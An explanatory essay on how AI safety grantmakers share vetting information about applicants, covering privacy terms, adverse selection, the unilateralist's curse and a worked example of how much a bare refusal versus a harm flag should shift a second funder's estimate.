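# How AI safety funders consult one another and share information about applicants

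## The funders and the problem consultation is meant to solve

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work outside universities and AI companies depends on grants, and a few philanthropic funders supply most of the grant money. The people who run these funders tend to know one another, often receive the same applications, and sometimes discuss them. Consultation means asking another funder what it thinks or has learned about an applicant before making a grant. People in the field disagree about whether this is a sensible precaution or a way for a small circle to decide who gets funded.

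### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. It mostly looks for projects itself, and sometimes looks for people to start them. Its *Project Tailwind*, for example, is a 2026 call for founders willing to take on safety problems that nobody has yet taken responsibility for. Its grants vary widely in size. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed one of $37,000 and another of $1.6 million, while *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy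 AI systems under control, runs on a grant of $36 million.

The table sets it beside seven others. Some of the sums are estimates, and several include causes other than AI safety.

| Funder | Money per year | Typical grant | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion in 2025, all causes; AI safety giving on course to more than double in 2026 | High hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars | Mostly its own search; open calls for training programmes and career changes |
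| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026, all causes | About $300,000 in its community programme | Separate teams by cause; an "AI resilience" team covers model safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025; about $177 million for AI in the first half of 2026 | About $1 million on average in 2025 | Its own search; occasional calls for proposals |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026, all causes | $100,000 to $15 million | Its own search; most unsolicited proposals get no reply |
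| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $30–40 million | $300,000 to $400,000 on average | Application rounds, plus faster "speculation grants" |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in its first round; four rounds a year planned | Depends on who joins the round | Open applications, plus some from other funders |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | About $6 million in the past | $5,000 to $200,000 | Open applications |
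| Manifund | About $3 million in the first half of 2026 | Small; recorded gifts include $10,000 and $25,000 | Public proposals |

Longview mainly advises rich donors. It designs giving plans for them and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and relies on outside evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve took part in 2025, three of them anonymously. In a procedure called the S-process, software divides the money according to what each Recommender would fund.

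LTFF serves individuals and new projects. Its part-time staff are equivalent to about one full-time person, and in 2026 it was looking for new leadership. Manifund runs a public website where regranters use budgets given to them by donors to make grants on their own judgement. The newest, Lightcone Commons, opened in 2026 as a platform where several funders use a version of the S-process together, and it has since decided its first round.

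The eight funders overlap in both money and people. Tallinn, Moskovitz and LTFF all put money into the first Lightcone Commons round. Oliver Habryka, who launched the platform, had earlier worked on grants for both LTFF and SFF. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has evaluated for SFF four times, also signed up to evaluate for Lightcone Commons. The same person may therefore evaluate an applicant at more than one funder.

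### What a grantmaker learns, and why it stays private

Applicants have an incentive to present their projects favourably, so a grantmaker spends much of her time looking for what they leave out. She reads their earlier work, calls former employers, asks a specialist whether the method could succeed, and tries to find out how much money the project already has. She also hears rumours, some of which are true. All of this is vetting information, which means anything a funder learns about an applicant while deciding whether to fund them.

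Funders publish very little of what they hear about applicants. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* justifies one grant by citing the applicant's past work and the fact that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him". This is a normal way to choose, but readers who don't know the recommenders can't judge how much weight their recommendations deserve.

Funders have decent reasons for the silence. Former colleagues will usually share bad reports only in confidence. Applicants want privacy too. In LTFF's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52 grantees, with $1.41 million between them, who asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. Rejected applicants have more to lose from publicity. A funder who publishes doubts about a named person risks a quarrel or a lawsuit, and writing up a refusal takes time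 that a part-time fund manager could spend on the next application.

Some funders have tried to be more open. Manifund publishes who gave what and why. One regranter there explained that his $25,000 gift was about half of his remaining budget, and admitted that it fell outside what he had meant to fund. As a result of this openness, applicants cannot tell Manifund anything in private. Lightcone Commons keeps applications off the open web but shows them to every funder and evaluator on its platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* allows those readers to pass an application on to outside references, and lets applicants with highly sensitive information ask evaluators to contact them for it directly.

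Most of the large funders publish many of their grants, but almost no funder names the applicants it refuses. LTFF paid out 327 grants in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover and accepted 37.4 per cent of applications, which implies roughly 550 refusals. The fund has publicly described some applications it narrowly rejected, but without names, so a donor who wants to know whether it turned down a particular person has to ask.

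### One project, five funders

Suppose two engineers want $150,000 to collect working attacks on the safeguards of AI models and publish them in a searchable library, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. One funder shows the plan to a security researcher, who thinks the library would help criminals more than developers. A second hears from a former employer that the lead engineer once published a software flaw before the affected company could fix it. A third thinks $150,000 is too much for a list that volunteers already keep, and a fourth doesn't fund software. All four send the same short, polite rejection without giving their reasons. A fifth funder, new to the field, reads a well-written application from two competent people, hears nothing against them, and funds the project.

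If the security researcher was right, the library now does harm despite the four refusals. This is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits, so harmful things happen too often even if nobody is reckless or stupid. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* gives the release of rabbits in Australia as a real example, and stresses that the danger grows with the number of people who act on their own judgement.

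The chance that a harmful project gets funded rises quickly with the number of funders. If each funder has a one in ten chance of mistakenly approving the project, and five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 per cent. With ten funders, it is 65 per cent. Real funders tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers these figures, but each additional funder still gives a bad project another chance. The usual remedies are to talk before acting, to decide as a group, or to defer to the other funders.

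The fifth funder has another problem, which would exist even if no project could cause harm. Suppose that 100 projects apply to an experienced funder and half of them are good. The funder picks 40 of the good ones and, by mistake, 10 of the bad ones. Of the 50 projects still looking for money, only 10 are good. A newcomer who assumes that half of these remaining projects deserve grants will waste a lot of money. Economists call this adverse selection. The projects still seeking funds are worse than average because better-informed funders have already declined them. This holds only if the earlier funders knew something about the projects' quality. If a funder turned down the engineers' library because it never pays for software, its refusal would not be evidence that the library is a bad project.

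### Harm and poor value

If nobody used the library, it would waste $150,000 of the fifth funder's money and a year of the two engineers' time. That loss would fall mainly on the people who made the decision, and the other four funders had no particular duty to step in. But if the library helped criminals, it would harm people who had no say in the decision, and the harm would be just as great however many funders had declined to fund it.

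A downside concern is a reason to think that a project would do harm, rather than just achieve too little for its cost. In the example, the security researcher's opinion is a downside concern and the former employer's story probably is too, but the complaint about the price is not. Typical downside concerns in AI safety are that research would speed up dangerous capabilities, that a clumsy lobbying campaign would turn officials against the whole subject, or that the head of an organisation mistreats staff.

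Funders make worse decisions when they confuse doubts about a project's value with fears that it could do harm, because disagreement about value is mostly healthy. An odd but good project gets several chances when several funders decide separately, but only one if they all copy the first refusal. Having many independent funders is dangerous in itself only when a single mistaken grant could harm third parties. So a funder's report that they "passed" on a project is nearly useless, and may do damage, unless the funder also explains whether they feared harm or just had better things to fund.

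### The new donors

The field has fewer than a dozen large funders, so a funder can reach most of the field with a handful of messages. That is about to change because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces the resulting charitable money through three channels.

Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which has no announced timetable for spending it. About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. *TechCrunch* put the pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at roughly $53 billion. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's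 stock market filing describes those promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The employees matter most for consultation. Pollard notes that Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so half the staff would be more than 2,500 separate donors. Many will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, so they can give large sums without hiring anyone to check the recipients. One per cent of the employees' pledges and match would be about $760 million, or roughly twenty years of SFF's giving at its recent pace. Little of this money is available yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

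No one knows how much money will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. But their money will not necessarily go to AI safety. The $50 million round that the OpenAI Foundation announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026) went to 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. The money could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI companies too, in which case a crash would hurt both old and new donors.

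Still, even a modest share would bring in many people who can each approve a grant alone. Mowshowitz expects most of them to be very busy and to have expertise in other fields, and he predicts that by default some will fall prey to "predators in the ecosystem". Coefficient Giving is unlikely to bring them all together. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". An engineer with $2 million to give has no list of the projects that others have refused, and may not know whom to ask.

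### Precaution or gatekeeping

Some people think all this makes the case for consultation obvious. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worries about a return to the "freewheeling" grantmaking of 2022, when the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave budgets to regranters whose names it kept private. Anyone who shares that worry will think the four funders in the example should have talked to the fifth, since a phone call takes almost no effort and might prevent harm to everybody.

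Chen answered Young that the major errors of that period were "errors of omission not commission", meaning that failures to act did more damage than bad grants. If he is right, another layer of checking addresses the smaller problem and may make the larger one worse. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that organisations that regrant other people's money worry about negative selection and make correlated mistakes. These concerns give rise to the suspicion that consultation protects insiders. Where funders rely on recommendations from people they trust, a stranger starts at a disadvantage. If the same few people advise several funders, one vague doubt can lead all of them to reject an applicant, who may never learn that anyone voiced it.

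If consultation prevents harm, there should be cases in which several funders declined a project because of a downside concern, another funded it without knowing about that concern, and something bad followed. If consultation mainly protects insiders, people without connections should be refused disproportionately often, and some of the projects that every funder declined should have turned out well anyway. Both could be true. Acceptance rates such as LTFF's cannot show whether either is, because they do not separate dangerous applications from unpromising ones.

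## Asking another funder about an applicant

In 2023 an LTFF fund manager described donors who had paid for projects because they were sure LTFF would fund them anyway and thought they themselves could move faster. A colleague looked into those grants, found that LTFF had already declined some of the projects, and doubted that several others would have met the fund's standard. The donors had relied on LTFF's judgement without finding out what it was, though they could have done so with one message to the fund.

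A donor can no longer send that message, because LTFF's managers stepped back in August 2026 and closed the fund, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*. EA Funds, which housed the fund, replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund run by a new team. But anyone can still make the same mistake by assuming that a well-known funder would approve. To avoid it, a donor has to know in advance which funders have seen the project, and those funders have to be free to answer.

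### Where else the project applied

Applicants know which funders have seen their project, so the easiest way to find out is to ask on the application form. LTFF's managers complained that other funders often didn't think to do this, and that applicants didn't always mention being turned down.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to ask applicants about other funders in unusual detail. Its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, had applicants list the other funders they were approaching and roughly estimate their chances. They also had to name any funder that had declined similar work and guess at the reason. An optional question covered funders who had paid for the applicant's earlier work but were not funding the new project. Those funders are probably the best ones to call, since they have seen what the applicant did with the money.

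An applicant may leave out an embarrassing refusal, and even an honest applicant may not know why she was refused. LTFF rarely gave detailed reasons. One of its managers wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant but was talked out of sending it, and thought the fund would need about three times its staff before feedback became a priority. The lack of feedback is a loss for other funders too, because an applicant who has received reasons can pass them on and say which ones she disputes. At least one person in the field has done so when a funder asked.

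### Whether the grant justifies a question

Someone at Manifund suggested in 2023 that funders check with one another on grants above about $50,000 but not on smaller ones. They reasoned that every extra step delays the applicant's answer and money, and takes the time of the people asked.

A rough calculation shows why grant size matters. Suppose a question takes up $200 worth of staff time across both funders, and stopping a worthless grant saves its full amount. Asking pays for itself if it stops such a grant once in 50 times when the grants are $10,000, or once in 750 times when they are $150,000. Grants from LTFF's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, usually range from $10,000 to $150,000, so some would fall above the threshold and others below it.

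The calculation only accounts for wasted money, though. A cheap project can do as much damage as an expensive one, so a funder who suspects a project could do harm has reason to ask another funder about the applicant, whatever the size of the grant.

Asking other funders about every applicant would overwhelm a small team. LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 between March 2022 and March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. If it had asked four other funders about each of the 878, it would have sent some 3,500 questions, or about 14 every working day. Asking only about the 263 applications it funded would have meant about four a day. Those grants averaged around $35,000, so asking only about grants above $50,000 would probably have excluded most of them.

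In practice funders asked much less than that. Manifund had made about 20 grants by the time of the 2023 discussion and had checked two of them with other funders, namely LTFF and Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that used the S-process. It mostly held back because it didn't want to bother them.

### Whom to ask

A funder that asked another about an applicant would often learn nothing. Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF while also working at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the overlap between LTFF's higher-rated applicants and the applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes was around 10 per cent. She said this in a September 2023 question session hosted by Linch Zhang, another LTFF manager. If she was right, Open Philanthropy would have had no application from about nine in ten of LTFF's stronger candidates, though its staff might still have known some of them as former colleagues or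 students. The estimate is one person's impression from three years ago.

It makes sense to start with funders likely to have seen the project. Of the 13 AI safety funders on Manifund's list, only six took general applications in 2026: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving is worth asking when the project fits one of its open calls.

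A small funder can also have another funder judge all its applications on one subject. The blogger behind ACX Grants, a programme that covers many causes, sometimes asked large foundations whether they had seen an application. But he sent everything to do with AI to LTFF, which had offered to judge it, according to passages collected in *Long Term Future Fund*, an unofficial compilation of his posts. This meant he didn't have to ask about each AI application, but it left those applicants to a single judge.

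Among the large funders, LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy went furthest in consulting each other about applicants. By 2023 they had been exchanging views semi-systematically for about a year. They could not do this for most of LTFF's applications, partly because of data protection and partly because the messages were sensitive.

Bergal could pass on what she knew between the two staffs, but her dual role did not give either funder more staff time. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, explained in the same question session that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every application that LTFF liked but could not afford. The two funders were working out a way for LTFF to share such applications while leaving Open Philanthropy free to ignore them.

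A wider channel was also being prepared in 2023, where a grantmaker would be able to name an applicant and ask anyone with views on them to reply privately. LTFF hoped to include its sister fund for community projects, the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on long-term risks, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, and perhaps Longview and another European group, Effective Giving. It did not expect to reach universities, government bodies or rich individuals in any systematic way, so the donors in the opening example would still have been left out. Someone at Manifund preferred a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read, and said that 97 per cent of the time they would be happy for the applicant and everyone else to see their views.

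Nobody has said publicly that the private channel ever opened. In 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, written by the developers of a new public database for funders, still complained that what experienced grantmakers think "lives in private conversations that never reach new funders". The developers have a product to promote, but their complaint fits the other evidence. Funders do share more applications than they did in 2023. Lightcone Commons, for example, began with live applications imported from LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. For an opinion on a project outside that pool, a funder still has to know someone to ask.

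### What applicants have agreed to

When one funder asks another about an engineer, it reveals that the engineer has applied for funding. The other funder's answer may reveal what the application contained or what a referee thought of it. Most funders' terms deal with sharing that is meant to help the applicant, in which one funder passes an application to another that might want to fund it.

LTFF sometimes asked other funders about an applicant, after getting the applicant's permission. It also offered to forward some applications to private donors or larger funders when the applicant wanted the grant kept out of public reports and LTFF was uncomfortable funding it on those terms. Its successor's practice is less clear. Effective Ventures' *Privacy Policy* (2026), which mentions EA Funds by name, allows staff to consult "trusted informal advisors" about a grant application but has no clause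 on passing applications to other funders. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new team lists coordination with other funders among the advantages of seeing thousands of applications but does not describe how this coordination will work.

At Coefficient Giving the terms depend on the form:

- Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers grant applications in general, and allows the organisation to "occasionally" share personal information with its funding partners.
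- In its call for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving lets applicants indicate whether it may show their materials to other potential funders. More than 20 other philanthropists have told it that they want to hear about grants it recommends in this area.
- The team that funds training and community-building shares applications with other funders in a small number of cases, and only if the form has asked the applicant about it. This comes from Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*, which still carries the old name and may have been overtaken.
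- In a call from the global health side of the organisation, Deena Mousa reverses the default. Promising applications that it can't support may go to other funders unless the applicant objects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives itself the most freedom to share applications. Its 2026 terms let it show an application to anyone it enlists as an evaluator, and to other funders who might want to support the work or judge it in hindsight. The older form required applicants to accept this, but let them choose whether reviewers could tell outsiders that they had applied, how much they had asked for, and what reviewers had written about them. SFF warned that some reviewers might look more favourably on applicants who agreed, because openness makes it easier to check facts with outsiders, but said others would sympathise with a refusal. Applicants who need the money may feel they have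 little choice but to agree.

Longview Philanthropy has the strictest rules on sharing information. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), it shares a grantee's personal information with other interested funders only with the grantee's explicit consent. Its rules on receiving information are looser, so other organisations may send it details about potential grantees, and it may ask informal advisers to help assess a grant. If every funder adopted these terms, funders could ask one another about applicants but could seldom answer, because they would need that consent.

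These clauses fit consultation badly. A funder answering a question about a project it declined isn't trying to find it other funding, and the useful part of the answer is an opinion the applicant has never seen. Coefficient Giving's general policy may be loose enough to cover sharing that opinion. SFF's terms seem to rule it out, since SFF promises not to share its evaluations without permission except in the cases above. A funder that plans to consult others could say so on its application form, name the funders it usually asks and let the applicant object. Applicants would then know what to expect, but this would not meet every legal requirement.

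### Putting the question and waiting for the answer

Asking "Any thoughts on this person?" invites gossip and leaves the other funder to guess what matters. It is better to ask whether the funder has read an application for this project, whether it reached a decision, and whether it feared harm or simply preferred other uses of the money. LTFF once asked another funder why it had declined one of LTFF's applicants. The other funder described serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, which LTFF thought mattered a great deal in that field.

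The funder then waits until the last colleague replies. If each colleague has an 80 per cent chance of answering within two days, the chance that all of them answer by then is 64 per cent with two colleagues and 33 per cent with five. One remedy, also from Manifund, is to announce that the grant will go ahead in 48 hours unless somebody objects. This caps the delay, but it treats silence as consent, even from a colleague who is away and can't object. That seems acceptable for an ordinary grant, but if the funder already has a downside concern, it would be safer to wait for the one or two people most likely to know something.

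Delay matters because the applicants are often individuals with rent to pay. The Transformative AI Fund's founders point out that people who can't get funding in time may take a safer job or start a PhD instead. LTFF was already slow. Parikh put its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 at 29 days, and in September 2023 Zhang thought the average was about two months, because some cases took a long time. Zhang attributed part of the delay to a shortage of money, which led the fund to hold some applications back and try to refer others to other grantmakers. A week spent waiting for colleagues would have added about a quarter to the median.

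A funder places much less burden on the colleagues it consults if it decides in rounds. It can send each colleague one list of, say, 40 likely grantees and ask for any serious concerns, so consulting three colleagues takes three messages. A funder that decides on applications as they arrive would have to send 120 separate questions, each interrupting someone's other work. Checking in a batch also delays applicants less, since they are already waiting for the round to end. SFF tells applicants that evaluation may take three to five months, and a week of checking can easily fit within that time.

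LTFF tried a fixed round in early 2025 and promised to answer within a month and a half of the deadline, according to *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*. Its successor has gone back to deciding all year round to be faster. Lightcone Commons combines the two approaches by accepting applications at any time but making most of its decisions every three months. It leaves two months between the deadline and the recommendations, which is plenty of time to circulate a list among funders. A fund that decides continuously could also save up its questions and send them every Friday, so that it interrupts other funders only once a week, though its applicants would wait a few days longer.

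### Keeping a record

Grantmakers change jobs often. Several of LTFF's managers joined and left during Bergal's time there, and the fund later closed. If a grantmaker gets an answer over the phone and doesn't pass it on, their successor will either ask again or, worse, half remember that there was "some problem" with the applicant.

A short note of the conversation prevents most of these problems. It should give the date, who answered, whether they had evaluated the project or only heard about it, what kind of concern they had, and whether they agreed to have it repeated. Recording whether the opinion is second-hand matters most, because if a funder writes down "Longview has doubts" when someone at Longview was only passing on what LTFF had told them, the next reader will count one opinion as two.

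The note should also be fair, because the applicant may read it one day. According to Longview's policy, people in the UK may have the right to get a copy of the personal information Longview holds about them and to have mistakes in it corrected.

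## Reading another funder's refusal

A funder that asks others about a project will often hear that another funder has already turned it down. How much this matters depends on the reason. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), Linch Zhang, the LTFF manager quoted earlier, gave four possible explanations for why a project is still unfunded. Either no other funder has looked at it, or one has declined it for bad reasons, for reasons that don't matter to the new funder, or for good reasons. The new funder usually can't tell which explanation applies.

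### Why a project may still lack money

Funders sometimes treat the lack of a grant from another funder as a refusal. Dawn Drescher, who co-founded the platform AI Safety Impact Markets, had heard of funders reasoning that if a project fell within LTFF's field and LTFF hadn't funded it, something was probably wrong with it. That doesn't follow if the project never applied to LTFF. Linch limited his own warning to projects a donor hears about through the usual effective altruism channels. A project a donor finds through a private network is less likely to have applied to any existing funder.

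Grantmakers also turn down good projects by mistake. Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought would be really good, and sometimes missed something that made a grant look pretty bad. She often couldn't tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application herself. A donor who hears only that another funder declined has much less information than she had.

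Manifold, a prediction-market company that Austin Chen co-founded, did well after two programmes refused it. One was Y Combinator, which backs start-ups, and the other was an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas. ACX Grants funded Manifold, and Bergal later named it among LTFF's great grants. Chen admits that it looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied, so the refusals may have been reasonable at the time.

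Many refusals have more to do with the funder than with the project. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, LTFF's successor doesn't expect to make any grants above about $1 million, so it would turn away a large organisation however good it was. One of LTFF's outgoing managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies or policy work, were legally complicated or risked the reputation of the charity that housed the fund. Over time, this limited which grants the manager would consider. A private donor might not face the same limits.

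A refusal can also reflect the limits of a grantmaker's knowledge. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew. It also set a high bar for some subjects, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. An applicant with an unusual idea could therefore be refused there and still deserve money from a funder who understands the idea better.

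A refusal may also reflect the funder's budget. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants planned to distribute about $5 million and received some 600 applications asking for about $150 million, so it had to refuse nearly all of them, whatever their quality. LTFF's budget was less tight, but *The grant decision boundary*, a fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, told donors that more money would pay for projects similar to these or slightly weaker.

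A funder may decline a project that it likes. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes how applications are scored at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of LTFF's managers also make grants. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others can add their own scores. The fund approves the grant only if the average passes a threshold of between 2.5 and 3. It would therefore refuse an application that averaged 2, even though the managers, on balance, thought well of it.

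When LTFF closed, it said it might, with the applicants' permission, pass promising applications to its successor, including some it had decided not to fund.

### What LTFF found when it looked

Linch described cases to show what a good reason for refusal looks like. He changed some details and merged some of the cases to protect the applicants, so outsiders can't check them. Many of the projects later got money from other funders or private donors. He chose the cases partly because they involved possible harm, which makes them more alarming than a typical refusal. LTFF refused most unsuccessful applications because it didn't think the likely results justified the cost.

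An academic proposed safety research in a subject that none of LTFF's managers knew. Linch asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that the supposedly new line of research was common in that field.

**Disguised capabilities work.** One application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from people in the community. After reading it closely and discussing it, the managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. The applicant may not have meant to disguise anything, but this is a downside concern for a funder that worries about speeding up AI, as ARM Fund does.

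LTFF refused one promising applicant because an earlier LTFF grant had produced no results, not even negative ones, and the applicant hadn't explained why. It refused others because it considered their earlier results mediocre, which Linch thought was perhaps the most common reason on his list.

**Doubts about competence.** Besides the project leader whom another funder had warned LTFF about, there were doubts about an applicant who wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of an academic field that rarely contributes to it. An acquaintance in that general field told Linch that the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the field's usual standards. But the acquaintance didn't know the applicant's exact specialism, so a funder with better contacts might reasonably disagree.

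**Doubts about integrity.** A fund manager had heard rumours about an applicant. Linch investigated and found enough to make him uncomfortable recommending a grant. He said such findings could include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to other people at work or broken contracts.

In one case, Linch was worried by some minor warning signs in an applicant's history and had started to look into them when he learned that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his fears had come true. He concluded that too much caution can do more harm than good. If the other funder had first asked LTFF and heard only that it "had concerns", it might have dropped a good project.

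It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of reason applies. A commenter, Yellow, thought the unoriginal research was a matter of judgement, which each funder should assess independently. Linch replied that he saw it as a matter of character, presumably because the academic had presented familiar work as new. The scientist's report was the same either way, but a second funder would react very differently to "not very original" than to "misled us", so it would do better to ask what the scientist actually said.

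### A hundred proposals

A refusal without a stated reason is weak evidence that a proposal is harmful. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 10 are harmful, 60 are of low value and 30 are worthwhile. It declines 95 per cent of the harmful ones, 90 per cent of the low-value ones and, because money is short, 50 per cent of the worthwhile ones.

The funder can also flag an applicant, which means telling another funder about a downside concern or a doubt. In this example, all flags are about harm. Suppose the funder flags 60 per cent of the harmful proposals and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the rest. The fractions in the table are averages over many such batches.

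| Type of proposal | Received | Declined | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Low value | 60 | 54 | 1.2 |
| Worthwhile | 30 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 78.5 | 7.8 |

Before asking anyone, a second funder should assume that a proposal from this batch has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. That chance rises to about 12 per cent (9.5 out of 78.5) if the funder learns only that the first funder declined the proposal, and to about 77 per cent (6 out of 7.8) if it learns that the first funder flagged it.

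The difference arises because the funder declines most harmless proposals too. It turns down 95 per cent of harmful proposals and about 77 per cent of harmless ones, so a harmful proposal is only 1.24 times as likely to be declined. If the odds of harm start at 10 to 90, a refusal raises them to about 12.4 to 90. A flag raises them to 300 to 90, because a harmful proposal is 30 times as likely as a harmless one to get a flag (60 per cent against 2 per cent).

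A refusal given without reasons is better evidence about a proposal's value than about its danger. It lowers the chance that the proposal is worthwhile from 30 per cent to 19 per cent, an example of adverse selection. A donor who would otherwise have funded the project without a close look should therefore examine it carefully first, but has little reason to suspect that it is dangerous.

If the first funder says it declined the project but saw no danger in it, the second funder should be less worried about harm than before it asked. Assuming that the first funder declines everything it flags, 70.7 of its refusals are for projects it did not flag, and only 3.5 of those are harmful. The chance of harm is then about 5 per cent, half the starting figure. A refusal can therefore raise or lower the second funder's estimate of harm, depending on the reason for it.

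The numbers are invented, but the funder's acceptance rate of 21.5 per cent is realistic. LTFF funded 16 per cent of the applications it received in 2020 and 30 per cent between March 2022 and March 2023. A refusal from a funder with less money would be even weaker evidence of harm. If the funder could pay for only 3 of the 100 proposals, and the 97 it declined included all 10 harmful ones, a refusal would raise the chance of harm from 10 per cent to 10.3 per cent.

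The most questionable assumption is that the funder wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless proposals. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent, it would raise 9 false alarms for every 6 correct ones, and a flagged proposal would have a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent, that chance would fall to 25 per cent. A flag would still be better evidence of harm than a bare refusal until the funder wrongly flagged nearly half of all harmless proposals, but well below that rate it would stop being a good enough reason to reject a project without checking.

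Nobody knows how often real funders raise false alarms. In a comment under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Parikh said that quite a few grants that seem marginal to some people seem "pretty negative" to others, particularly more experienced managers. Those managers may notice real dangers that others miss, or they may have become too suspicious. Either way, competent people disagree about harm often enough that a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent may be too low.

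The assumption that ten proposals in 100 are harmful may also be too high. In an argument about how much funders should worry over bad grants, Chen used hypothetical portfolios in which three or four projects in 100 did serious damage. If four proposals in 100 are harmful, a bare refusal raises the chance of harm from 4 per cent to 5 per cent, while a flag raises it to 56 per cent. The flag is less conclusive than it was at ten in 100, but it still provides nearly all the information.

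### What to ask after a "no"

A funder that hears of a refusal should therefore ask for the reason and the facts behind it. "A scientist told us that several groups already do this" gives the new funder something to check, whereas "Not a good fit" doesn't help. Niki Kotsenko, another commenter on Linch's post, pointed out that some reasons also last longer than others. If the applicant was the problem, every funder should probably refuse. A weak proposal may have improved since the refusal, and a refusal for lack of money is no evidence against the project. Kotsenko asked how common each reason was, but no other commenter answered.

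Applicants often can't say why another funder rejected them. In a call for proposals that closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving said it did not plan to give feedback on most of the proposals it rejected. A new funder will usually have to ask the funder that refused, unless both use Lightcone Commons, where funders can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money.

A funder should also ask how long the other funder studied the application. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call first submitted a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy expected to respond within two weeks. A refusal at that stage meant only that the summary hadn't persuaded anyone to investigate. Some applicants got a "revise and resubmit" response, which a colleague may misremember as a refusal.

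LTFF asked for full applications, but its managers generally worked only 3 to 10 hours a week. A team of ten, each working five hours a week all year, would have had about three hours for each of the 878 applications that arrived in the year to March 2023. By then, most applications had only one manager reviewing them, with Bergal taking a second look. Three hours may be plenty for a simple request from a known researcher, but that isn't much time if the grantmaker has to find an expert in an unfamiliar science.

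If several people did read the application, it helps to know whether they agreed. At ARM Fund, scores of 2, 2 and 1 would lead to a refusal, and so would 4, 4 and −3, which have the same average. In the first case, three people mildly liked the project. In the second, two thought it excellent and one presumably thought it would do harm, so the new funder should talk to that third person.

Finally, the new funder should **ask whether the other funder reached its decision independently**. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote that its managers had little time and often deferred to other people's impressions of applicants. They were also more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation when an application would have taken a long time to assess, such as one from a new organisation with a large budget. A donor who learned that both funders had rejected an applicant might then have counted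 one evaluation twice.

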